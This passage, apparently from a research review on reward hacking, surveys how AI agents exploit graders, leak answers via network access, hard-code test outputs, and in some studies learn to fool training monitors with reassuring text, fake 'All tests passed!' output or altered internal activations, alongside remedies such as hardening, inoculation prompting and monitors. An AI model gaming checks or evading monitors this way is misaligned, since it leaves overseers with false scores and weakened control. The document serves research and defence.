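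Constraint loopholes and algorithmic simplification, which make up 18 percent of the labels, are harder to place because they depend on what the task asked for. A trivial method is a solution if it works on every input the task allows, but it exploits incomplete checks if it works only on the test inputs. The last two categories, which make up 2 percent, describe the harm an exploit does and how the agent talks about it, so neither concerns a boundary.

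Sorting the cases by what they exploited removes some of the overlap. A run with hollow code, made-up outputs and unused keywords has three labels in Terminal Wrench but falls into only one class here. However, most of the dataset ends up in the evaluator class, which is little help to someone who has to repair 331 tasks. The dataset also tests only part of the scheme. The simulator and human-rater classes are empty because the agents worked on actual computer systems and programs scored them. The dataset also provides little evidence about training code, since Bercovich and colleagues describe the exploits as specific to each task and not to the software that runs the benchmark.

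Some of the badly fitting categories were also hard to detect. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run was, and measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a random exploit run gets a higher rating than a random legitimate one. The AUC was 0.97 when GPT-5.4 was given the agent's full reasoning, 0.95 when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and 0.92 when GPT-5.4 was given only the commands and their outputs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate runs, it caught 82 percent of exploits with the full reasoning and 44 percent without it.

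The rewriting lowered the AUC most for algorithmic simplification (by 0.04) and constraint loopholes (by 0.03). Exploits in these two categories look the most like ordinary work, so the agent's account of its plan may be the clearest sign that it knew it was taking a shortcut.

### Do people and models agree on the labels?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

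κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Even deciding whether a run is reward hacking can be difficult. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two AI judges read 1,258 runs. The judges agreed on 93.6 percent of them, for a kappa of 0.872. On one type of task, no-signal classification, they agreed on 86.4 percent of runs, but kappa was only 0.521. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which these figures imply was about 50 percent overall and 72 percent for this task. Chance agreement was higher here because the judges usually answered "no", and both found reward hacking in only 41 of the task's 420 runs. In all 41, the evidence lay in the course of the whole run, not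 in any visible piece of code.

Three software engineers labeled sessions in TRACE, and their agreement was good for a list of 54 techniques, with a kappa of 0.776 on whether a session contained reward hacking and 0.820 on its type. But these sessions were probably easier to label than natural exploits, because Claude Opus 4.5 had written them from the definitions of the techniques, under instructions to represent each one faithfully. Even so, Deshpande and colleagues found that about 39 percent of the sessions contained more than one type. The most common pair was altering tests and writing code for specific test cases.

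Deshpande and colleagues also ran the same models on the sessions repeatedly to see whether their answers changed. The answers always matched for code aimed at specific test cases, but matched 70.0 percent of the time for style manipulation and 57.1 percent for runtime manipulation, which includes changing global variables or stored results to influence a test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 at naming tricks that involve test suites, and at most about 0.4 at naming leakage, misuse of tools and style manipulation.

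Merging datasets adds another source of disagreement. Quan and colleagues mostly assign categories according to the label a dataset already had, so similar changes to an evaluator can end up in different categories. In Countdown-Code, a dataset based on an arithmetic game, removing a check from the test file counts as reward tampering, while in TRACE, weakening a test counts as evaluation gaming. Quan and colleagues define environment exploitation to include changing a timeout, but TRACE lists longer timeouts under altered tests, so those examples also go into evaluation gaming.

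These choices affect what a detection rate means. Quan and colleagues asked several models whether each transcript, a record of a task and the response to it, showed reward hacking. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models.

| Category | Transcripts | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 334 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Output style gaming | 2,261 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 66.2% |
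| Deception | 407 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Environment exploitation | 43 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 79.1% |

Good detectors almost never missed reward tampering in these transcripts, but they only had to recognise one trick in one game. All 334 transcripts in that category come from Countdown-Code. Half of them are honest, and the other half all remove the same check. The figures for environment exploitation are also uncertain, because they rest on only 43 transcripts.

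### Who decides where the boundary is?

A more basic objection is that no boundary was ever set between reward hacking and legitimate solutions. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad ones. Both of these solutions surprised people, and only someone who knew what the designers wanted could say which was a failure.

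A small chess experiment supports the same point about instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier test in which a prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a very strong program. Only a win scored. The model could access Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

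Minh Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In all five games, the model read the file first, did not use the engine, and lost. After trying 41 wordings, Minh Hoang found that replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, with no file, cut engine use to 1 game in 10.

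Five games is a small sample, since a model that used the engine 45 percent of the time would still avoid it in all five about once in 20 tries. But the fall from 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck, and three of the other wordings produced no engine use in ten games each. Minh Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The model's failure to disclose the engine counts slightly against this reading, though a model that saw nothing unusual in using it might not have mentioned it.

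Under the boundary scheme, the chess case resembles leakage. Its class depends on what the people who wrote the test intended, and the prompt did not make that clear. If they assumed a win was evidence of the model's own skill, the model exploited the evaluator, whether or not it understood the instruction. If they would have accepted an engine as part of the model's ability, nothing went wrong.

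In a comment on the essay, Brendan Long objects that a clearer prompt solves the wrong problem. Minh Hoang could try different phrasings until one worked, but someone who relies on an AI system has to know in advance that it will do what they meant. Long's objection is a good reason to treat the original result as a failure, but it doesn't make the boundary easier to locate.

### Several labels and a stated order

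Overlapping categories are still usable if researchers say how they apply them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) applies fixed rules to the log of each run, records every category that applies, and picks a primary one by a stated order of precedence. Anyone with the logs can repeat the classification or try a different order.

Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the rules on 47. In the other three, the agent had listed the contents of a folder but not used what it found, so the disagreement was about whether an exploit had occurred, not its category. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 6 percent. The rules flagged only 6.5 percent of runs in the benchmark's normal set-up, so they could be missing almost as many exploits as they find.

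The order of precedence also affects the totals. RH-Detect includes runs from MALT, a METR dataset in which one run can have several labels. Quan and colleagues give sabotage priority over hard-coded solutions, so a run with both labels counts as deception. If the order were reversed, it would count as evaluation gaming. Totals of primary categories from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same order, while totals of all labels are not affected by the order.

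Classifying a case by the first boundary that failed is also a rule of precedence. Its order is less arbitrary than most because it follows the steps by which an action becomes a score, but it can still discard information. When o3 took the correct answer from the scoring system's memory and also disabled the command that made the timer wait, the timer came earlier in those steps, so a single label would record the sensor exploit and omit the leaked answer. Listing both, with the timer first, keeps the information an engineer needs.

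No order of precedence can settle the chess case, because it is unclear whether any label applies. The people who run such a test can settle it by writing down beforehand whether the model may use an engine.

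## Does each class need its own remedy?

Most repairs work for only one class. The white lines that helped people judge the claw's grip would not help with a physics engine that misses collisions, and fixing the engine would not stop a coding agent from reading the answer in a project's history. Developers who rely on these repairs need one for each part of the scoring process, and another whenever someone finds a new exploit. The alternative is to change the model's general disposition to exploit weaknesses. A model without that disposition would not exploit any component, including those that nobody has checked.

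Closing one route to the internet did not stop OpenAI's agents from looking for others. After the company rebuilt its package server in July 2026, they found another in less than two days. But if developers leave an exploit in place during training, the model keeps earning reward for using it, which works against any attempt to change its disposition. Some systems, such as a network that steers a simulated robot, have no concept of cheating, so changing dispositions is mainly an option for language models.

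### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for separate remedies. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its code, from tampering with its inputs, such as feeding it a false picture. For each kind, they look for agent designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal. Tampering is an instrumental goal if the agent can do it and doing it raises the reward the agent observes.

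Their running example is the grid world of diamonds and rocks, whose floor tiles set how much each object is worth. Suppose that at every time step, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 point and a rock loses 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. The agent can change those settings. It therefore steps on the rock tile, which makes rocks worth +1, and delivers one diamond and one rock for 1 + 1 = 2 points per step.

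Everitt and colleagues call their remedy current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). At time k, the agent imagines the states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the settings in force now:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Under the current settings, delivering one of each object is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while delivering only the diamond is worth 1. The agent gains nothing by stepping on the tile.

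The design also has to specify how the agent reasons about its own later choices. In a harder version of the example, the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks, but a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect its current reward function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always use its current reward function has no reason to avoid the correction or touch the tiles, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. A third design treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward, so the agent visits the user as soon as it can. Its designers must specify how far it should trust that evidence, and a mistake could make it ignore a valid correction.

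Current-RF optimisation does not stop an agent from falsifying the reward function's inputs. In another version of the example, the agent sees only four squares of the grid and can add fake diamonds to its view. This leaves the reward function's settings unchanged, and under those settings the fake diamonds count as much as real ones.

The remedy for this is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest view. To predict what the agent will see next, its predictive model has to keep track of which diamonds are fake, because all the pictures disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth. A reward function that uses those beliefs will give nothing for the fakes. This would not protect the reward function itself, because an agent that could rewrite the function could make it reward any belief. But the two remedies are compatible. An agent that scores its predicted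 beliefs with its current reward function and its current predictive model has, under certain assumptions, no instrumental goal to tamper with either the function or its inputs.

Those assumptions are demanding. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This would fail if other people could read the function and treated the agent differently as a result. The agent's beliefs must reflect progress on the task, and the reward function must interpret them correctly, or the agent could earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. The designs also do not help with choosing a good reward.

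These designs are hard to apply to today's language models, because training reinforces whatever the scoring process rewarded, whether or not the model used a reward function to score a plan. Everitt and colleagues also left practical algorithms to future work. But their analysis suggests that careless engineering is not the only reason separate remedies are needed. Even in an ideal planner, removing the incentive to alter one component can leave the incentive to fool another.

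### Hardening the task

Everitt and colleagues did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents became more capable. Developers of language models still rely on such barriers, and Thaman measured how much they help. The Reward Hacking Benchmark gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks such as searching logs, training a small model and speeding up a program. Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories: leakage, tampering with the evaluation, skipping required steps, exploiting a weak output checker or proxy, tailoring the work to visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation.

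In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It found an index of the answers in the folder holding the grader's files and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of the roughly eight needed for an honest solution. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It found that the submission checker never loaded the model, so it submitted invented results and an empty model file. Hiding the grader's files would not have stopped such a submission from passing if the checker still never loaded the model.

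Thaman tested four hardening measures separately and then together.

| Measure | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Remove files the task does not need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Randomise file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Protect the grader and make it reject malformed outputs | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

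Together the measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after). No single measure removed even half of the exploits, which supports the case for specific repairs. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the original 6.5, so some measures must have blocked the same exploits. The table gives only totals, so it does not show which measure worked against which category. (The baseline of 6.5 percent is also higher than the simple average of the 13 models' individual rates, 4.6 percent, so it probably includes other runs.)

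Hardening limits what a model can exploit, but how often a model tries also depends on how difficult the task is. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited the tasks more often. o3's rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent, which was too small a change to be significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models was clear. A model that behaves well on an easy benchmark may still exploit harder tasks.

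### Blocking leaks during training

Hardening is more difficult when agents need some of the access that they could misuse. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a coding model on real software projects. The researchers removed the branches, tags and links that agents could use to find later fixes. But as the model improved, it learned to reconnect a project to GitHub, or to download the code again with tools such as `git clone` and `curl`. The researchers did not want to turn off the network completely, because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation.

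Instead, they blocked any command that contained both a link to the project's repository and a network keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent what was prohibited. After inspecting transcripts by hand, they concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the exploits. The average attempt also grew from 50 turns to 130 during training with the blocker, which they interpret as the model learning to work on longer problems. They do not report exploit rates with and without the blocker, so the size of its effect is unclear.

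A rule like this covers one particular way of getting the answer. An agent could still run `pip install --upgrade`, which contains no repository link, to fetch a version of the package that already includes the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a stricter repair, which isolates the sandbox from the network and keeps local copies of the packages the task needs. Its developers also deleted later commits and cleared caches that might contain answers, but an agent assigned to look for exploits still found many routes they had missed. They then tightened the restrictions and ran the agent again. This kind of search is probably the best way to test a repair, although it will miss exploits beyond the searching agent's ability.

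### Repairs that reject correct answers

The obvious way to repair an incomplete test suite is to add tests, which language models can easily write. Rajan (2026) checked how well this works in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first released in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, trying to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. On 11 tasks (22.4 percent), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the share averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. The number of tasks that seem to need repair therefore depends on which model attacks them.

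A language model then wrote tests that were supposed to reject the exploits, and Rajan ran each new test on the reference fix. Of 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9 percent) wrongly rejected the fix. Some of those imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

The median task from earlier shows how a repair test can fail. Suppose someone wants to block the function that returns the mean and adds these two tests:

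```python
assert median([1, 2, 9]) == 4
assert median([2, 4, 6]) == 4
```

The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, but their mean is 4, so the first test rejects a correct function and accepts the exploit. The second accepts both functions, so it doesn't block the exploit. In training, a test like the first would be worse than no repair because honest attempts could never earn the reward.

An AI judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Across several versions of the repair process, the judge predicted that 92 tests would block the exploits they targeted. Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the tests, and only 31 were right. In the version that did not first check new tests against the reference fix, the judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

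Repairs work better when developers check them properly. Rajan later found 324 wrong fixes in a public training set and, for 290 of them, produced tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. But a test that rejects one wrong fix may accept another. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker still exploited 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Rajan also cites a project that cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9 percent to 12.1 percent by repeatedly attacking and repairing the benchmark. This is a large improvement, but it would still leave many opportunities for exploitation in a long training run.

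### Asking a model not to exploit

An instruction would be the easiest way to change a model's behaviour for every class at once. METR tried several instructions in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

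None of the instructions came close to solving the problem. METR may have made 20 attempts with each prompt, which would explain why every rate is a multiple of 5%. If so, the model exploited the task 16 times without an added instruction and between 14 and 19 times with one. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence that asking for the intended method made things worse.

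Newer models seem to follow such instructions better. In Roth and colleagues' test with planted answers, most models exploited the tasks less after a general warning, and hardly at all when the instructions named the forbidden folder. But a designer who knows which folder to name could delete it instead, so the general warning is the more useful test of a model's disposition to exploit tasks, and many exploits still occurred after that warning.

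### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried giving models permission to exploit their tasks. As mentioned earlier, models in their research that learned to reward hack also began to sabotage safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026), like other researchers, call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

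Inoculation prompting tries to prevent that spread in four steps:

1. Developers choose training tasks that they know or suspect a model can exploit.
2. They add a statement to the prompt that makes exploits acceptable. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts includes the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".
3. They train the model as usual. It exploits the tasks and earns the reward, but it is now doing something that the prompt allows.
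4. They leave out the statement when they use the model for other work.

Without the statement, training rewards the model for an action it associates with misbehaviour, and this may strengthen a broader tendency to misbehave. The statement makes the same action consistent with following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attributes the effect to the model learning to connect the exploit with an unusual prompt that it will not see in normal use. According to Rogero, researchers still do not understand well why the method works.

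Inoculation does not repair the task or stop the model from exploiting it in training. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation can even make a model learn an exploit faster. The training score therefore remains misleading, and a model that gets its reward through exploits may learn little of the skill the task was supposed to teach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes labelling training examples by how they were evaluated, so that a model can learn how its behaviour should change under better evaluation. The paper tests this only in two deliberately small experiments.

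#### A replication and a failed alternative

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned on a set of unrelated scenarios, including one where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. With an inoculation prompt, the model still learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to do so.

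They also tried to change the model's attitude before the training began. They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses, and trained the model on them. The model then spoke more favourably about reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved more of its own exploits. But when it later learned to exploit the coding tasks, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

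In this case, the model's answers suggested that the intervention had worked, but its later behaviour showed that it hadn't. Asking a model about its disposition may therefore not be enough to confirm that an intervention has changed it.

#### Gaps in inoculation

Inoculation does not always work. Jose and Stastny found a benefit in their own set-up, but they cite another replication in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. The result may depend on the model, the prompt or the training.

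In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts while training models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and obvious lies. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training. Even harmless prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehaviour. An instruction that forbids exploits might therefore bring back some of the behaviour that inoculation was meant to prevent, though the experiments did not test this for reward hacking.

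A related experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss such a problem almost entirely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless conversations, without inoculation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 25 percent when prompted to format its answers like code.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, while MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The problem generally shrank but did not disappear when the model had written the examples itself or when they included written reasoning. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning than in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, but developers should test it with prompts that look like the training prompts.

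### Monitors used during training

Developers can also use a monitor to check a model's outputs during training and penalise any exploits it finds. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three kinds of task that it learned to exploit without any encouragement. In coding tasks, it could redefine the function that tested its code. In medical chats, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In short biographies, it could raise its score by adding false details, because the reward gave too much weight to detail. Since the three exploits work differently, the study is a useful test of whether one remedy works in different settings.

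One monitor was a language model that read the outputs. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model being trained as it writes. In the coding tasks, the model learned the exploit in most runs despite a simple penalty from either monitor.

A fixed penalty should have worked if the monitors had stayed accurate. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned 3 more, and Wong and colleagues' figures imply that a detected exploit lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, an exploit earns on average

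0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10 percent of honest attempts, their average reward is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

At first, the model therefore earns more reward by being honest. But if the false alarm rate stays the same, it earns more by exploiting once the monitor catches fewer than 75 percent of exploits. The model can push the detection rate below that level by making its exploits harder to recognise.

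When the language model was the monitor, Qwen3-4B learned to surround exploits with reassuring explanations. The share of exploits followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 percent without a monitor to 29 percent with one. Some programs also printed "All tests passed!" The same outputs fooled three other judges not used in training, so changing judges afterwards would not have exposed all the exploits. When the probe was the monitor, Qwen3-4B first took advantage of the probe's existing mistakes, then changed its own internal numbers in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

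A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and one with 70 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that started out more accurate. The real monitors' mistakes were consistent, so the model could learn to exploit them, which it could not do with random mistakes.

Stronger penalties discouraged exploits but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. In the harshest probe set-up, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving incorrect answers. Dropping suspicious outputs from training instead of penalising them prevented the model from changing its internal numbers to fool the probe, but the model could still exploit mistakes the probe already made. Easier coding problems also helped, as 60 percent of unmonitored runs learned the exploit on an easier set, compared with all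 runs on the hard set.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other tasks. A stronger judge that flagged more outputs, combined with easier problems, reduced agreement with wrong guesses in the medical chats by 23.2 percentage points and false details in the biographies by 86.2 points. An improved probe reduced the first by 22.4 points but the second by only 9. In the biographies, two of the changes, using easier problems and dropping suspicious outputs, made the probe slightly less effective. A monitor can cover several kinds of exploit, but developers may have to adjust it for each one, as they would a repair.

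A monitor that affects the reward is effectively another learned judge, and a model can exploit it like any other. Penalising visible reasoning about exploits can also teach models to hide that reasoning. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitors cannot replace careful task design. Their study used one small model and exploits they already knew about.

### Is there a single disposition to change?

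A single remedy for all classes would be most plausible if a model had one general tendency to exploit. Thaman's results offer some support for such a tendency. Apart from ties, the 13 models rank in the same order in all four groups of tasks, as they would if each had a general level of willingness to exploit. But the four groups share tools and have similar scoring set-ups. The order can change across benchmarks that differ more, as it did for GLM-5.2 between Roth and colleagues' planted files and ImpossibleBench.

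MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that learning one exploit can affect behaviour far beyond the original task. This makes repairs more valuable, because a model cannot learn anything else from an exploit that no longer earns reward. Jose and Stastny's models showed less misalignment when trained on a version of the tasks without the exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recommends that developers both keep the checking code read-only and remove exploits from the examples that a model learns to imitate.

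For known weaknesses, there is stronger evidence for repairing each component than for changing the model's disposition to exploit them. Changing that disposition would matter most for weaknesses that nobody has found, but researchers have mainly tested ways of doing so on exploits they already knew about. So for now, each class still needs its own repair.

| Class | Repair | Evidence | What the repair leaves open |
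|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Correct the physics, or retrain a world model on real recordings | Amigo and colleagues' final policy lifted a real box in 8 of 10 attempts | Errors that no policy has exploited yet |
| Sensor | Add an independent measurement, or base a planning agent's reward on its beliefs | An oscilloscope exposed Layzell's false oscillators; Everitt and colleagues give theoretical results for belief-based rewards | Systems that can falsify every measurement, and beliefs that the reward function misreads |
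| Evaluator: scoring program | Protect the grader, add tests and run them on a correct solution | Four measures cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% in Thaman's benchmark, which also included leakage; Rajan produced verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes | Wrong solutions that the new tests still accept |
| Evaluator: leakage | Delete later versions and restrict network access | Cao and colleagues found exploits effectively eliminated on manual inspection | Other copies of the answer, such as newer packages |
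| Evaluator: learned judge | Improve the judge and limit optimisation against it | True reward fell more slowly with Gao and colleagues' larger reward models | Outputs unlike those the judge learned from |
| Human rater | Show the evidence that raters lack | White lines made the claw's distance from the object easier to judge | Convincing errors that raters cannot recognise |
| Training code | Isolate the machinery and close known routes | OpenAI repaired its package server, but agents found another route in less than two days | Routes that nobody has found |
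| Several classes, in language models | Use inoculation prompts or monitors during training | Inoculation limited wider misalignment in Jose and Stastny's tests; improved monitors reduced exploits in Wong and colleagues' tests | Exploits during inoculated training, prompts that bring misalignment back, and evasion of monitors |

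## Which classes become more common as models grow more capable?

Knowing which classes of exploit are growing would help developers decide what to fix first. Older reports of reward hacking mostly describe simulated bodies, games and circuits, while recent ones mostly describe coding agents. This shows a change in each class's share of reported cases, but not how often models use an exploit when they have the chance (the exploit rate) or how sophisticated the exploits have become.

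### Share, rate and sophistication

The number of reported cases in a class is roughly

cases = N × e × q,

where N is the number of attempts at tasks with a weakness of that class, e is the exploit rate, and q is the probability that someone notices an exploit and publishes it. A class's share is its number of cases divided by the total for all classes, so it can rise because of any of the three, or because another class shrank.

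Suppose researchers examine 1,000 attempts in each of two years and publish every exploit. By the later year, they have mostly switched from training simulated bodies to training coding agents.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in simulators | 900 | 100 |
| Exploit rate in simulators | 10% | 10% |
| Simulator cases | 90 | 10 |
| Attempts at coding tasks | 100 | 900 |
| Exploit rate on coding tasks | 20% | 8% |
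| Coding cases | 20 | 72 |
| Coding share of all cases | 18% | 88% |

Agents' exploit rate on coding tasks fell by more than half, but someone who saw only the published cases might conclude that agents had become much more inclined to cheat on them. That person might also think that engineers had fixed their simulators, although the simulators' exploit rate had not changed.

Real collections have the same problem, and q is rarely known. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 6.0 percent of them as reward hacking, 1.2 percent as test tampering and 43.4 percent as overeagerness. These are unverified reports from people who noticed something wrong and posted about it. Few such people train simulated robots, and few would notice a well-hidden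 exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns that METR's published examples are not estimates of how common the behaviour is.

The exploit rate also depends on both a model's ability to find an exploit and its willingness to use one. EleutherAI separated these by testing models with and without a request to look for exploits. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5 percent. Qwen's low rate is therefore weak evidence of what it could do if its training or instructions made it more willing.

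Sophistication is harder to measure than exploit rate. It could mean the number of steps in an exploit, how much the model had to work out about the scoring process, or whether it hid what it had done. A model that hard-codes answers in 30 percent of attempts has a higher exploit rate than one that breaks into a server in 1 percent, but most people would worry more about the second.

### Abrupt shifts as agents improve

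The first controlled evidence came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four environments with proxy rewards that differed from the true goal, and varied the agents' ability by changing factors including network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge so that the other cars did not have to slow down.

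An example with invented numbers shows how waiting can raise the proxy, average speed. If the car merges, all ten cars might travel at 20 metres per second. If it waits, nine might travel at 25 while it stays at 0, which raises the average to 22.5 even though one driver never arrives.

Pan and colleagues found that such changes could be abrupt. Above a certain level of ability, the agent switched strategies and true reward dropped sharply. A developer who had tested only weaker agents would have seen proxy and true reward rise together, with no warning of the drop. But the highway car exploited a flawed objective, since the simulator, the speed measurement and the training code all worked as built. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward hacking can appear suddenly as ability grows, but only indirect evidence about exploits of a simulator, a sensor or any other part of the scoring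 process.

Greater ability does not always have this effect. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against learned reward models, one model began to lose true reward at about the same point as a model a fifth its size. Later comparisons of language models have mostly been less controlled, because the models differ in several ways at once. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, for instance, could reflect training, ability or both.

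*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied sudden changes during training in 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes. It defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were exploits. Models that exploited the loopholes more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem could make onset much earlier or later, even for the same starting model.

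To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a small simulator that tracks only how likely the model is to solve each problem, exploit it or do something else. In simplified form, the probabilities change by

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ),

where Sₜ holds the probabilities at step t, Bₜ counts what the model did in the latest batch of attempts, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The factor α strengthens or weakens habits the model already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on another.

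The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to predict when reward hacking would begin in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. When the simulator was used to choose a better order for the same problems, training went on 96.6 percent longer before hacking began. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

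These results come from small models and two known loopholes. Still, if the order of the problems can nearly double the time before exploits take over, a difference in exploit rate between two commercial models may come as much from how their developers trained them as from how capable they are.

### Conflicting results on exploit rates

In September 2026, Rogero reviewed the evidence on how exploit rates vary with capability and called it mixed. Three of the studies in the table come from that review. The UK's AISI looked at the same question in its cybersecurity tests.

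| Study | What it measured | Trend as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | Exploits on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions | Up, except among Claude models |
| SpecBench, May 2026 | Reward hacking by coding agents on long tasks | Down |
| Cursor's audit, June 2026 | Reward hacking on coding benchmarks, including retrieval of known fixes | Up, except among GPT models |
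| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Share of runs with a detected attempt to cheat | No clear trend |

ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that no correct solution can pass, which means that any pass is an exploit. GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76 percent of tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, but in only 2.9 percent of tasks in a similar set based on short contest problems.

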